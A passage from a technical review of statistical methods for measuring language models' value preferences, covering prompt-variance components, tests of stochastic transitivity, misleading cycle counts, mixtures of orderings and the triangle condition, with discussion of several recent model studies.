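With two orders, six wordings, five contexts and five repeats, each pair needs 300 answers. The four values in the running example would take 1,800 answers. Twenty values would take 57,000, or 22,800 with two repeats instead of five.

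Messing requires the wordings to share the same task, answer format and level of reasoning, because a prompt that changes any of these may measure something else. Wordings that meet this condition count as random draws from all the ways of asking the question, so the result should generalize to untested wordings. Messing treats the choice of model and the temperature as fixed, since experimenters select them deliberately. The same reasoning applies to order and task context, because there are only two orders, and five hand-picked tasks are not a random sample of everything a model might do.

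Standard software for mixed-effects models, which combine fixed and random factors, can estimate all the components at once. The logistic version suits choices between two options because, like the Bradley–Terry model, it works with log odds. For a simple example in percentages, suppose a language model chooses between honesty and autonomy in three contexts. The table gives its true probability of choosing honesty in each context, averaged over wordings.

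| Context | Honesty first | Honesty second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No task | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| News article | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| School essay | 60% | 40% | 50% |

The overall average is 67%, and the three context averages have a variance of 0.0156 around it. Order moves every probability up or down by 10 percentage points, which gives a variance of 0.0100. If wordings add a standard deviation of 5 points, their variance is 0.0025. Context therefore accounts for 55% of the variation between prompts, order for 36% and wording for 9%. The example has no interactions, but real data may, such as order mattering more in one context than in another, so the statistical model should include interaction terms.

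Researchers need to subtract sampling noise before calculating such shares of the variance. With five answers to each prompt, the noise would add about 0.039 to the variance of the observed percentages, more than the other three sources combined. The software can estimate it from the differences between repeats of the same prompt.

The components also show where to spend the remaining budget. In Messing's safety example, models judged whether replies were safe. Using three prompts and three judge models instead of one of each reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with five prompts, three judges and eight repeats, cost 120 times as much as the one-prompt, one-judge design and reduced the standard error by only another 5%.

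Averaging over option orders is reasonable, because nothing about a value depends on whether it appears first, as long as the report also gives the results for each order separately. The average is preferably taken on the log-odds scale. The same holds for wordings that mean the same thing. Averaging over contexts is harder to justify, because the result depends on the mix of contexts. In the example, the average of 67% would fall if the experimenter replaced the news article with a second kind of school work. The average also hides that the model is evenly split when writing an essay.

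The range of a value's ranks across contexts shows such differences without much statistics. If honesty ranks second overall, and between first and third across five contexts, readers can judge how far to trust the ranking in a new task. But the range grows with the number of contexts even if the model's priorities never change. In the running example, the gap between harm avoidance and honesty is 0.69, with a standard error of 0.17 from 540 answers. Splitting those answers across five contexts raises the standard error to about 0.38 in each. The two values then have a 3.4% chance of swapping places in any one context, and a 16% chance of swapping in at least one of the five.

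The experimenter can use simulation to estimate how much a value's rank would vary across contexts if context had no effect. Each of a thousand simulations generates choices from the pooled scores and the estimated effects of order and wording, with the same number of answers per context as in the real data. It then refits the scores in each context and records the range of each value's ranks. If a value's observed range is wider than nearly all of its simulated ranges, its priority depends on the task.

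## Testing whether the choices are transitive

Fitted scores always form an ordering, even when the choices contain cycles, so an experimenter has to test the choices for transitivity before trusting the scores. Because sampling alone can produce cycles among single answers, the usual test is for stochastic transitivity, which compares how often a model picks A over C with how often it picks A over B and B over C.

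### Weak, moderate and strong forms

Suppose a model picks honesty over autonomy 90% of the time and autonomy over fairness 70% of the time. Each form of stochastic transitivity sets a different minimum for how often the model must pick honesty over fairness.

| Form | Requirement | Minimum for honesty over fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least one half | 50% |
| Moderate | At least the smaller of the other two probabilities | 70% |
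| Strong | At least the larger of the other two probabilities | 90% |

A model that picks honesty over fairness 60% of the time passes the weak form but fails the other two. If it did so 80% of the time, it would also pass the moderate form. Papers define the moderate form slightly differently. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of how worms choose between smells, uses the definition in the table. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) requires the probability being tested to be greater than the smaller of the other two, unless all three are equal.

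The items can be ranked so that the model picks the higher one in any pair at least half the time exactly when the weak form holds for every triple. Bradley–Terry scores also require the strong form, because the score gap between honesty and fairness is the sum of the two smaller gaps. A model's choices can therefore give a clear ranking but fit a single scale badly. Chawla and colleagues found violations of the strong form in every model and task they tested, and these were larger than sampling noise around a single ordering could explain. A mixture of several orderings could explain them.

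If a model answers one prompt with a single token, changing the temperature does not affect whether its choices satisfy any of the three forms of transitivity, because it never changes which of two probabilities is larger. Tests with a fixed threshold do depend on temperature. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) used thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. A model that picks one option 75% of the time at temperature 1 reaches the 90% threshold at temperature 0.5. The paper tested 20 open-weight models on gambles known to produce cyclic choices in people, and found substantial violations of transitivity in many of the models.

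### Why cycle counts mislead

Many researchers count cycles. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), for example, scores models by the share of triples in which their choices are consistent. The three pairwise choices in a triple have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would score 0.75 on average. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, a study of fish, uses this rate as its chance baseline.

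Easy comparisons lower the number of cycles. If a model picks A over B, B over C and A over C, each with probability *p*, one answer per pair produces a cycle with probability

p²(1 − p) + (1 − p)²p = p(1 − p).

This is 25% for coin flips, 9% when *p* is 0.9 and about 1% when *p* is 0.99.

A low count may therefore show only that most items were far apart. In the earlier example of 50 outcomes in five groups of ten, imagine a model that always prefers the better group but chooses at random within each group. A cycle is possible only when all three outcomes come from the same group, as they do in 600 of the 19,600 triples. On average, a quarter of those 600 form cycles. The overall rate is then 0.8%, about as low as the rate under 1% in *Utility Engineering*, even though this model has no order within any group. Similarly, the transitivity scores from 0.957 to 1.000 that *The Innate Economic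 Preferences of Language Models* reports for choices between portfolios do not show how consistent the models were on the closest comparisons.

The number of cycles also does not measure how far the choices are from an ordering. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober show in *Transitivity of Preferences* that reversing one pair in an otherwise perfect ranking can create one cycle or 100. In a ranking of 20 values, reversing the choice between the first and third values creates one cycle, because only one value lies between them. Reversing the choice between the first and twentieth creates 18.

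Repeating each question does not always remove cycles that arise by chance. If a model is exactly indifferent between three values, its majority choices still form a cycle a quarter of the time, even with 101 answers per pair. A better test is to count the cycles among items with similar scores and compare that with the count in answers simulated from the fitted scores.

### Confirming transitivity from sampled answers

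Noise can easily look like intransitivity, as in the best-known evidence for cycles in people's choices. In 1969, Amos Tversky had eight students compare five gambles, choosing 20 times between each pair, and concluded that people could be intransitive. Regenwetter and colleagues report that when Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a correct statistical test, only one violation remained significant.

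But the lack of a significant violation does not show that choices are transitive, because a small sample may miss real cycles. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, reverses the burden of proof. The test starts from the assumption that weak transitivity fails and rejects this assumption only if the answers contradict every possible cycle strongly enough. With *n* answers per pair, it works as follows:

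1. Take a triple of values and one of the two directions in which it could form a cycle.
2. For each pair whose majority goes against that cycle, calculate 2n[r ln(2r) + (1 − r) ln(2(1 − r))], where *r* is the share of answers for one of the two values. Add up the results.
3. Repeat for both directions and all triples, and keep the smallest total, *T*.
4. Conclude that weak transitivity holds if *T* is above 4.23, which gives an error rate of about 5% in large samples.

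In the running example with 90 answers per pair, one possible cycle puts honesty above harm avoidance, autonomy above honesty, and harm avoidance above autonomy. The first two links each go against a 67% majority and contribute 10.2, for a total of 20.4. This is the smallest total for any possible cycle, so *T* is 20.4 and the test confirms weak transitivity. With 15 answers per pair and nearly the same shares, *T* is 3.4 and the test does not confirm it.

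The 5% error rate applies no matter how many values the experimenter compares. But the test requires the same number of answers for every pair. It also treats all the answers as independent, even though answers that share a wording are not.

### Seven moral principles in five models

Wasson and colleagues (November 2026) avoided sampling noise by reading first-token probabilities. Their seven principles were the moral foundations, including liberty, with care split into emotional and physical care. For each principle, they took six one-sentence violations that people had rated for wrongness, one at each level of severity. For physical care, the most severe violation is a boy setting traps to kill stray cats, and the mildest is a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler.

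At each level, the models compared all 21 pairs of violations and chose the morally worse one. The researchers then swapped the two sentences in each pair and asked again. Five models, six levels and two orders made 60 sets of 21 choice probabilities. The researchers tested each set against three models of transitive choice:

- The weak utility model requires one ranking that the language model follows at least half the time for every pair, which is the weak form of transitivity.
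- The high certainty model requires one ranking that it follows at least 90% of the time for every pair.
- The general random utility model allows a mixture of rankings, with one drawn at random for each choice.

A mixture of rankings still constrains the probabilities. If honesty beats autonomy 90% of the time and autonomy beats fairness 90% of the time, both relations hold in at least 80% of the rankings, so honesty must beat fairness at least 80% of the time. If it wins only 70% of the time, the choices pass the weak form but no mixture of rankings can explain them. A mixture can also produce choices that fail the weak form, for example when honesty beats autonomy 60% of the time and autonomy beats fairness 60% of the time, but honesty beats fairness only 40% of the time.

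| Language model | Weak utility, sets passed out of 12 | High certainty | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All five | 36 of 60 (60%) | 8 of 60 (13%) | 13 of 60 (22%) |

A pass rate of 60% is far above chance. Seven items have 7! = 5,040 possible rankings, while the 21 choices can come out in 2²¹ = 2,097,152 ways. Random choices would therefore be transitive only 0.24% of the time, for an expected 0.14 passes in 60 sets instead of 36. The chance rate is 75% for three items and 12% for five, so pass rates from lists of different lengths are not comparable.

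The failures were also mostly small. The published results list 39 violating triples out of 2,100, or 1.9%, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. Of the 24 sets that failed, 15 contained only one such triple. Because the weak form has no margin for near ties, a shift from 51% to 49% in one pair can make a whole set fail. Near ties may not explain every violation, since GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 both failed on the same three sentences, in both orders, at the second severity level. The sentences describe someone interrupting a mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general saying he would never buy American products.

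Passing does not show that a model weighs moral principles either. If an experimenter lists the seven sentences and always shows the earlier one in each pair first, a model that always answers "1" produces a perfect ranking. Swapping the order within each pair would reverse that ranking.

### What changed when the sentences swapped places

Reversing the order of the sentences changed the ranking or the list of violations in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level. In eight of those, the choices passed the weak form of transitivity in one order but not the other. Of the five models, only GPT-5.2 (at three levels) and DeepSeek V3.2 (at one) gave the same result in both orders.

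The 87% figure combines changes of very different sizes. For GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, the two orders gave different rankings at seven levels, but those rankings disagreed on only one to three of the 21 pairs. At another level, DeepSeek V3.2 failed the weak form in one order and passed it in the other.

The other three models changed much more when the two sentences swapped places. Both orders produced a ranking in only five cases, and in each case the second ranking was nearly the reverse of the first. Across the five cases, 95 of the 105 pairs changed direction. A model that kept answering "1" or "2" after the swap would produce this pattern. In one of these reversed rankings, Grok 4.1 Fast judged an ambassador's jokes about Americans to be worse than setting traps to kill cats, with a probability of at least 90%.

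A strong preference for certain positions could explain this, but so could an error in matching the numbers to the sentences. Such a preference does not easily explain why Grok's ranking in the original order agreed with GPT-5.2's on 20 of the 21 pairs at the most severe level. Other researchers can check using the published raw token probabilities. Until they do, the smaller changes in GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 are safer evidence about how much a moral ranking depends on order.

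### How averaging can create an ordering

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's 12 sets of probabilities and repeated the tests. All the models except Llama 4 Maverick, four of the five, now passed both the weak form and the mixture test. These four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad, much like most people in an earlier experiment.

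The averaged rankings suggest a stability that the separate sets lack, which the researchers call an aggregation artefact. The averages for DeepSeek V3.2, Grok and Gemini matched none of the rankings from their separate sets. The paper claims the same about GPT-5.2, but its own results show that the model's average ranking matched its ranking at the fourth severity level in both orders.

Averaging makes the mixture test easier to pass because opposing choices pull the probabilities towards one half. With three items, any probabilities between one third and two thirds are compatible with a mixture of rankings. Gemini failed the mixture test in all 12 of its separate sets, but the average of those sets passed. An average of mixtures is itself a mixture, so if every set passes, the average must pass too.

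For the weak form, averaging can also destroy an ordering. The paper gives an example with three items:

| Set | A over B | B over C | A over C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 60% | 90% | A, B, C |
| Second | 20% | 90% | 0% | B, C, A |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 45% | Cycle |

An average can still describe a general tendency, but here that tendency may reflect the severity of the sentences more than the priority of the principles. People rated the physical-care violation as worse than the loyalty violation at every level. Their ratings, averaged over the six levels, produce the same order as GPT-5.2's average ranking for 18 of 21 pairs. Experimenters should therefore test each set for transitivity before averaging and report how many sets support the final ranking.

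Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off, and they note that reasoning might make choices more transitive or lead to different ones. They also did not check whether the models agreed with people about how severe each violation was or which principle it broke. These limits affect what we can infer about moral principles from the rankings more than they affect whether the 21 choices in a set were transitive.

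### Ladders of improving outcomes

The ladder experiment by Ajayi and colleagues (June 2026) covered models with and without reasoning. The researchers built the ladders from 146 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. A ladder about a recession, for example, would run from the deepest recession to the mildest. GPT-5.5 then checked that the steps were in a recognizable order and looked for unrelated changes between them, and 100 ladders remained after these checks.

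Each model compared every step with each of the 30 fixed statements 20 times, ten in each order, at temperature 0. This gave one curve of seven win rates for each pairing of ladder and statement, or 3,000 curves per model. A curve passed only if its win rate never fell, so one extra loss in 20 answers was enough to fail it.

Reasoning raised the GPT-5.4 models' pass rates at every size, but the two softer measures beside them give a more mixed picture:

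| GPT-5.4 model | Reasoning | Curves that never fell | Fit of a one-directional curve | Curves with a significant trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | Off | 25.3% | 0.853 | 86.1% |
| Nano | On | 58.2% | 0.928 | 76.8% |
| Mini | Off | 54.1% | 0.932 | 82.3% |
| Mini | On | 74.3% | 0.962 | 70.0% |
| Standard | Off | 41.3% | 0.880 | 77.2% |
| Standard | On | 58.6% | 0.914 | 66.3% |

Reasoning raised the pass rate by 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 2.1 for Nemotron 3 Super, but lowered it by 8.8 for GLM-4.5. GPT-5.4 had large gains, but its replies were limited to 150 or 200 output tokens, compared with 3,000 for the other three models. Such a limit can cut off long reasoning before the answer, and the researchers excluded replies without a readable answer.

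The paper treats any fall in the win rate after an outcome is improved as intransitivity. This is a much stricter test than checking for cycles. A cycle occurs when a model prefers an improved outcome A+ to A, and A to B, but prefers B to A+. The win rate can fall without creating a cycle. Suppose the model picks A+ over A nearly every time, A over B 80% of the time, and A+ over B 70% of the time. These choices violate strong transitivity but satisfy weak transitivity, so the outcomes can still be ranked A+, A, B.

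### Small dips and flat curves

Twenty answers per step are too few to apply such a strict rule to a gradually rising curve. Suppose a model's answers are independent and its true win rate rises from 20% to 80% in steps of 10 percentage points. The observed win rate would fall between the 50% and 60% steps about 21% of the time, and the whole curve would pass only 19% of the time, even though the true win rate rises at every step. A model with a true win rate of 50% at every step would pass 0.2% of the time, while one that always picked the ladder's outcome would pass every time.

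Repeats at temperature 0 are not independent, so the 20 answers may contain little more information than two answers, one for each order. Ajayi and colleagues also report that win rates were often close to 0 or 1. In those cases, a fall in the win rate is more likely to come from the wording of a step or a near tie than from random sampling. Each step had only one wording, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a better outcome from the effect of new wording.

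The paper's less strict measures suggest that many failures were dips in curves with a clear trend. One measure fits the closest curve that only rises or only falls, and calculates how much of the variation in the win rates that curve explains. The average was 0.932 out of 1, while seven points of pure noise would average at most about 0.53. A falling curve can score as high as a rising one, so this measure does not show by itself that models preferred the better steps.

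The Jonckheere–Terpstra test checks for an upward trend across all the answers for a curve. It found a significant trend in 77.2% of curves on average. For GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, the figure was 86.1%, though only 25.3% of its curves never fell. At least 60.8% of its curves therefore had a significant upward trend but dipped at least once. The test counts repeated answers as separate evidence, so it probably overstates how many trends are reliable.

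The trend test also suggests that flat curves inflated the top pass rate. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed on 80.1% of curves, but only 58.0% had a significant upward trend. At least 22.1% of its curves therefore passed without reliable evidence that the model responded to the improvements. Reasoning also lowered the share of curves with a significant trend for all three sizes of GPT-5.4, so some of the gain in pass rates may have come from flatter curves.

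Differences between subjects are harder to interpret. Without reasoning, models passed on 68% of curves about life and species but only 38% of curves about personal freedom. With reasoning, they passed on 89% and 39%. The researchers suggest that models are less coherent on subjects where their training data contain real disagreement. But the test used only four ladders about life and species and three about personal freedom, so a few unusual sentences could account for much of the gap.

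Ajayi and colleagues describe two checks that could separate noise from real reversals, but do not report the results. One simulates new answers from the observed win rates and calculates how often the curve would never fall. The other counts a fall as real only if the 95% intervals of neighbouring steps do not overlap. With 20 independent answers per step, a fall from 15 wins would count only if the next step had six or fewer.

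The experiment would be stronger if it used several versions of each step, spread the answers across them, and reported two checks separately. The first is that the best step wins clearly more often than the worst, so a flat curve would fail it. The second is that no drop between steps is larger than sampling and wording can explain, so a small dip would no longer be enough to fail it.

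## Testing for several orderings in one model

If a language model's choices fail a transitivity test, the model may still follow an ordering every time it answers, but switch between different orderings from one answer to another.

### Condorcet's paradox

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described how majority votes can form a cycle even when every voter has a consistent ranking. The pooled lists in the earlier example form such a cycle. A third of them ranked harm avoidance first, then honesty, then autonomy; a third ranked honesty first, then autonomy, then harm avoidance; and a third ranked autonomy first, then harm avoidance, then honesty. A language model could also draw one of these three rankings at random for each paired question. It would then choose harm avoidance over honesty, honesty over autonomy, and autonomy over harm avoidance, each with probability 2/3. If the model answers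 each pair once, its answers form a cycle with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3, compared with 1/4 for coin flips.

The majority cycle disappears once the model draws one ranking more than half the time. If it draws the ranking that starts with harm avoidance 60% of the time and each of the other two 20% of the time, it picks harm avoidance over honesty 80% of the time, honesty over autonomy 80%, and harm avoidance over autonomy 60%. The majority choices now match the most common ranking, so a search for majority cycles would miss the other two. The choices still violate strong transitivity, which requires the model to pick harm avoidance over autonomy at least 80% of the time.

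Psychologists have also raised the possibility that a person's choices reflect several orderings. *Risky decision making* notes that a mixture of transitive patterns could have produced the choices that Tversky interpreted as intransitive in 1969.

### Measuring the violations

Chawla and colleagues (September 2026) looked for several orderings in seven open-weight models, all much weaker than the best models of December 2026. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the US city with more people, and the isotope with the longer half-life. The test for violations of strong transitivity has four steps:

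1. Rank the 50 items by their average win rate against all the others.
2. For every three items, calculate how far the probability of choosing the top item over the bottom one falls short of the larger of the other two probabilities. Count 0 if it does not fall short, and average over all 19,600 triples.
3. Fit a curve that predicts each choice probability from the gap between the two items' average win rates. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls when the gap grows.
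4. Simulate 1,000 sets of answers from this curve and calculate the average shortfall in each.

The effect size is the observed shortfall minus the average simulated one. Chawla and colleagues also ran the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and option order, so that differences between prompts could not cause the violations. The median effect size ranged from 2.6 to 9.2 percentage points on the moral dilemmas, 1.9 to 7.7 on half-lives, 1.1 to 5.8 on jokes and 0.02 to 6.3 on city populations.

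All these tests were significant at the 5% level, and most had a p-value of 0.001, the smallest that 1,000 simulations can give. The p-values don't measure the size of the excess. Qwen 3.6 35B's excess on city populations was also significant, though at 0.02 percentage points it hardly matters in practice.

The option labels may have contributed to the violations. In the published pseudocode, the program draws two random letters for each pair and keeps them for every wording and order. If a model prefers some letters to others, each pair has its own small bias, which can be miscounted as a violation. Chawla and colleagues suggested a check for label effects but did not run it. Drawing new letters for every query would prevent these pair-specific biases.

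The city results also show why a violation is not evidence against an underlying order, since cities have a correct order by population. DeepSeek-R1 14B's violations involved some cities more than others. Of the triples that included Denver, the 19th largest city in the country, 13.8% had violations, compared with an average of 5.7% across all triples.

### Fitting a mixture of orderings

To explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. For each answer, the language model is assumed to draw one set of scores and choose according to it, except that it sometimes picks at random. The probability of choosing item *i* over item *j* is

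p<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> π<sub>k</sub> [α<sub>k</sub>/2 + (1 − α<sub>k</sub>) / (1 + exp(−(u<sub>ik</sub> − u<sub>jk</sub>)))],

where π<sub>k</sub> is the share of answers that use ordering *k*, u<sub>ik</sub> is the score of item *i* in that ordering, and α<sub>k</sub> is the share of random answers. The random share is there because models asked to make a hard ethical choice sometimes state that they are picking at random.

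The fit allows up to five orderings and summarizes their weights as an effective number,

exp(−Σ<sub>k</sub> π<sub>k</sub> ln π<sub>k</sub>).

The effective number is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight, 2 if two orderings share it equally, and 1.38 if they split it 90 to 10. The table shows the effective number and the excess shortfall, in percentage points, for the moral dilemmas and the cities.

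| Model | Moral: excess | Moral: orderings | Cities: excess | Cities: orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 | 4.89 | 1.7 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.6 | 3.86 | 1.7 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.6 | 2.85 | 0.02 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 | 2.81 (unreliable fit) | 3.0 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 | 2.43 | 6.3 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 | 1.93 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 | 1.00 | 1.1 | 1.00 |

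DeepSeek's 4.89 is close to the maximum of five, so it is safer to read it as "many" moral outlooks than as exactly five. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered small numbers of orderings well but did worse with five. The estimation also failed its convergence checks for Qwen 2.5 on the moral dilemmas, Qwen 3.6 on half-lives, and DeepSeek and OLMo on jokes.

The number of orderings does not correspond to the size of the violations. Gemma 4 31B has a single ordering on the moral dilemmas but a larger excess than GPT-OSS 20B, which has nearly four. OLMo 3 7B has a single ordering on half-lives and an excess of 7.7 points. A single Bradley–Terry ordering always satisfies strong transitivity, even with random answers mixed in, so the single-ordering fits do not explain these violations.

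Part of the mismatch may arise because the mixtures pool all wordings and option orders, while the excess comes from separate prompts. Pooling could also make differences between prompts look like several orderings in the model. Half the wordings gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian judging jokes, and a model that ranks jokes differently in that role would appear to have two orderings. An experimenter can check for this by fitting the mixture to each prompt separately.

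Some of the fitted orderings are easy to interpret. Gemma 4 31B spares children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. In human answers to the same dilemmas, an ordering with 59% of the weight resembles Gemma 4 31B's (rank correlation 0.68), while another, with 26%, favors doctors and executives instead. DeepSeek's orderings of cities look more like confusion. Denver ranks third in two of them, which together have 41% of the weight, but 41st in the most common one. Gemma 3 12B's two moral orderings aren't easy to interpret, but they don't look like confusion either.

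A mixture of five orderings of 50 items has 254 parameters, compared with 49 for a plain Bradley–Terry model, so it will nearly always match the data used for fitting more closely. Chawla and colleagues therefore left out all answers for one-fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture did at least as well as a single ordering, with or without random answers. The gains were largest on the moral dilemmas and half-lives and small or absent on jokes and cities.

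Chawla and colleagues plot these gains without giving the numbers, and attribute the weak results on cities to models having close to one ordering there. But four of the seven models had between 2.2 and 4.9 orderings. For those models, the extra orderings may describe the fitted answers without helping much to predict others. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that nothing outside the choices yet confirms that the orderings are real. Analysing the models' written reasoning could provide such evidence.

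The mixture also does not show how long an ordering lasts. If a model kept the same ordering for a whole conversation, reminding it of its earlier choices should make the later ones more consistent. Song and colleagues tested this with 12 open-weight models choosing between gambles. Showing the models their ten most recent choices lowered the average number of sets that passed the weak form of transitivity from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30. These models are old and the task did not involve values, but the result does not support the idea of a stable ordering within each conversation.

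### One scale with unequal noise

Strong transitivity follows from equal noise, not from having a single ordering. In *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, Makhijani and Ugander (2018) stress that even weak transitivity is guaranteed only if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item.

In the earlier Thurstonian example, loyalty's changeable worth broke the strong form. The violation can be larger still. Suppose loyalty, honesty and thrift have mean worths of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. The choice probabilities are then

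- loyalty over honesty, Φ(1/√9.01) = 0.63
- honesty over thrift, Φ(1/√0.02) = 1.00
- loyalty over thrift, Φ(2/√9.01) = 0.75

Strong transitivity would require loyalty to beat thrift every time, but it does so only 75% of the time, even though all three values have fixed positions on one scale. DeepSeek's answers about Denver may be similar, with one item's position far less stable than the others'. Chawla and colleagues did not compare their mixture with a single scale that has a separate variance for each item, so the mixture's better predictions may partly reflect unequal noise.

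The moderate form of transitivity would be a better test here. In *Moderate Utility*, He and Natenzon (2023) prove that choice probabilities satisfy the moderate form exactly when they fit a model in which choice depends on the difference in utility divided by a measure of how different the two options are. Models with independent normal noise and unequal variances belong to this class, so they can violate the strong form but not the moderate one. In the example, loyalty beats thrift more often than it beats honesty, as the moderate form requires.

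In the mixture study, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Unless this cycle is due to sampling error, no Thurstonian model with independent noise can account for it, whatever the variances.

Other kinds of independent noise can produce cycles, though. Makhijani and Ugander give the example of four dice with these faces:

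- A: 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0
- B: 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3
- C: 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2
- D: 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1

Four dice can be numbered so that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with probability 2/3. Every roll of all four dice puts them in an order, so the cycle comes from a mixture of orderings. Any scale on which each item's worth varies randomly also produces a mixture of orderings. The question is whether a model switches between a few distinct orderings, as the pooled answers of people who disagree about the moral dilemmas would, or has one scale on which the worth of some items varies widely.

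### The triangle condition

The limit that a mixture of orderings places on choices among three items can be written as a formula. In a single ordering, if *x* is above *y* and *y* is above *z*, then *x* must be above *z*. The number of true statements among "*x* is above *y*" and "*y* is above *z*", minus 1 if "*x* is above *z*" is also true, is therefore never more than 1. Averaging over all the orderings in a mixture gives

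p(xy) + p(yz) − p(xz) ≤ 1,

where p(xy) is the probability of choosing *x* over *y*. The condition holds for any number of orderings with any weights. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, recommend testing people's choices against such a mixture instead of the weak form of transitivity.

If a model picks *x* over *y* 95% of the time, *y* over *z* 95% of the time, and *x* over *z* 60% of the time, its more frequent choice in each pair fits the single order *x*, *y*, *z*, but the left side of the inequality is 1.30. The table compares this case with the earlier examples.

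| Source of the choices | p(xy) | p(yz) | p(xz) | Strong form | Moderate form | Triangle sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scale, equal noise (running example) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 | Holds | Holds | 0.53 |
| One scale, unequal noise | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.75 | Fails | Holds | 0.88 |
| Three orderings, weighted 60, 20 and 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Fails | Fails | 1.00 |
| One order, with an unusually uncertain pair | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | Fails | Fails | 1.30 |

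The last row could describe a model that finds *x* and *z* hard to compare but can easily compare each of them with *y*. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, split such preferences into a part that fits a scale and a cyclic part. Splitting the log odds this way gives a scale with steps of 1.12 and a cyclic part of 1.83 that favours *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. There is no majority cycle because *x* is 2.23 above *z* on the scale, which outweighs the cyclic part. Singh and Davidov warn that a poor fit to one scale makes cycles likely but does not prove them.

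The triangle condition also means that if a mixture gives all three choices in a cycle the same probability, that probability cannot exceed two-thirds, the value reached in Condorcet's example. But a language model could combine all three rankings in every answer and go with the majority. It would then always pick harm avoidance over honesty, honesty over autonomy, and autonomy over harm avoidance. Makhijani and Ugander propose a choice model of this kind, in which each comparison is decided by a vote among several attributes of the items. A language model that weighs several considerations at once can thus fail the triangle condition even if each consideration gives a consistent ranking.

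A model can also pass the test without having a mixture of orderings. If it followed one cycle half the time and the reverse cycle the other half, it would choose each option in every pair 50% of the time, and those probabilities satisfy the condition.

### The conflict between the two studies

Wasson and colleagues tested whether a mixture of orderings could explain each of the 60 sets of moral choices they collected, and only 13 sets passed. They checked each set against all 5,040 possible orderings because the triangle condition is necessary but not sufficient for seven items. The low pass rate conflicts with Chawla and colleagues' view that a mixture explains models' inconsistencies, because a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is also a mixture of orderings and has to pass the same test.

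The results can both be true, since one study tested whether a mixture predicts better than a single ordering and the other tested whether a mixture fits exactly. A mixture can improve predictions and still miss some of the pattern. The exact test is very strict when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. If a model picks *x* over *y* and *y* over *z* 99% of the time, it must pick *x* over *z* at least 98% of the time to pass. At 92% it fails, even though its choices are decisive and follow one order. GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick both had sets where their choices followed one ranking at least 90% of the time in every pair but failed the mixture test.

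The most important difference between the studies is probably how the researchers read and combined the answers. Wasson and colleagues tested first-token probabilities separately for each option order. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to sampled answers pooled over four wordings and both option orders, and some of their models reasoned before answering. Pooling makes the mixture test easier to pass, as Wasson and colleagues' averages showed.

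Song and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They also used first-token probabilities but averaged them over the two option orders before testing. On average, their 20 models passed the mixture test on 25 to 28 of 30 sets of gambles, depending on the temperature, but Gemma 3 27B passed on only five or six. The pass rate rose with temperature, which Song and colleagues attribute to probabilities moving towards one half rather than to more coherent preferences. Each set had only five gambles, which also makes the test easier to pass than with seven moral principles.

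Comparing the models with people requires similar care. Wasson and colleagues adapted the experiment in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, where the choices of all 28 participants were consistent with a mixture of orderings. But that test had to allow for sampling noise in people's answers, whereas the test of the language models allowed for none.

The studies also have no models in common, and their items may invite different comparisons, since one uses 50 pedestrians who vary in age, sex and profession and the other uses seven one-sentence violations. Wasson and colleagues provide stronger evidence about single prompts, because pooling cannot hide a failure there. Their results make it doubtful that a mixture of orderings fully explains moral choices, but they do not rule it out as a useful approximation. Testing Chawla and colleagues' choices against the triangle condition for each wording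 and order separately, while allowing for sampling noise, would show the most violations a mixture could explain.

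## Testing whether a ranking predicts what the model does

Even a ranking that passes every transitivity test describes only the answers used to fit it. If it reflects a priority, it should also predict what the model does when the question changes. The change can be small, such as asking about pairs left out of the fit, or large, such as giving the model a task that never mentions the ranked values. A ranking that predicts answers to the left-out pairs may still fail to predict what the model does in such a task, so it should be tested on behaviour similar to what it is meant to predict.

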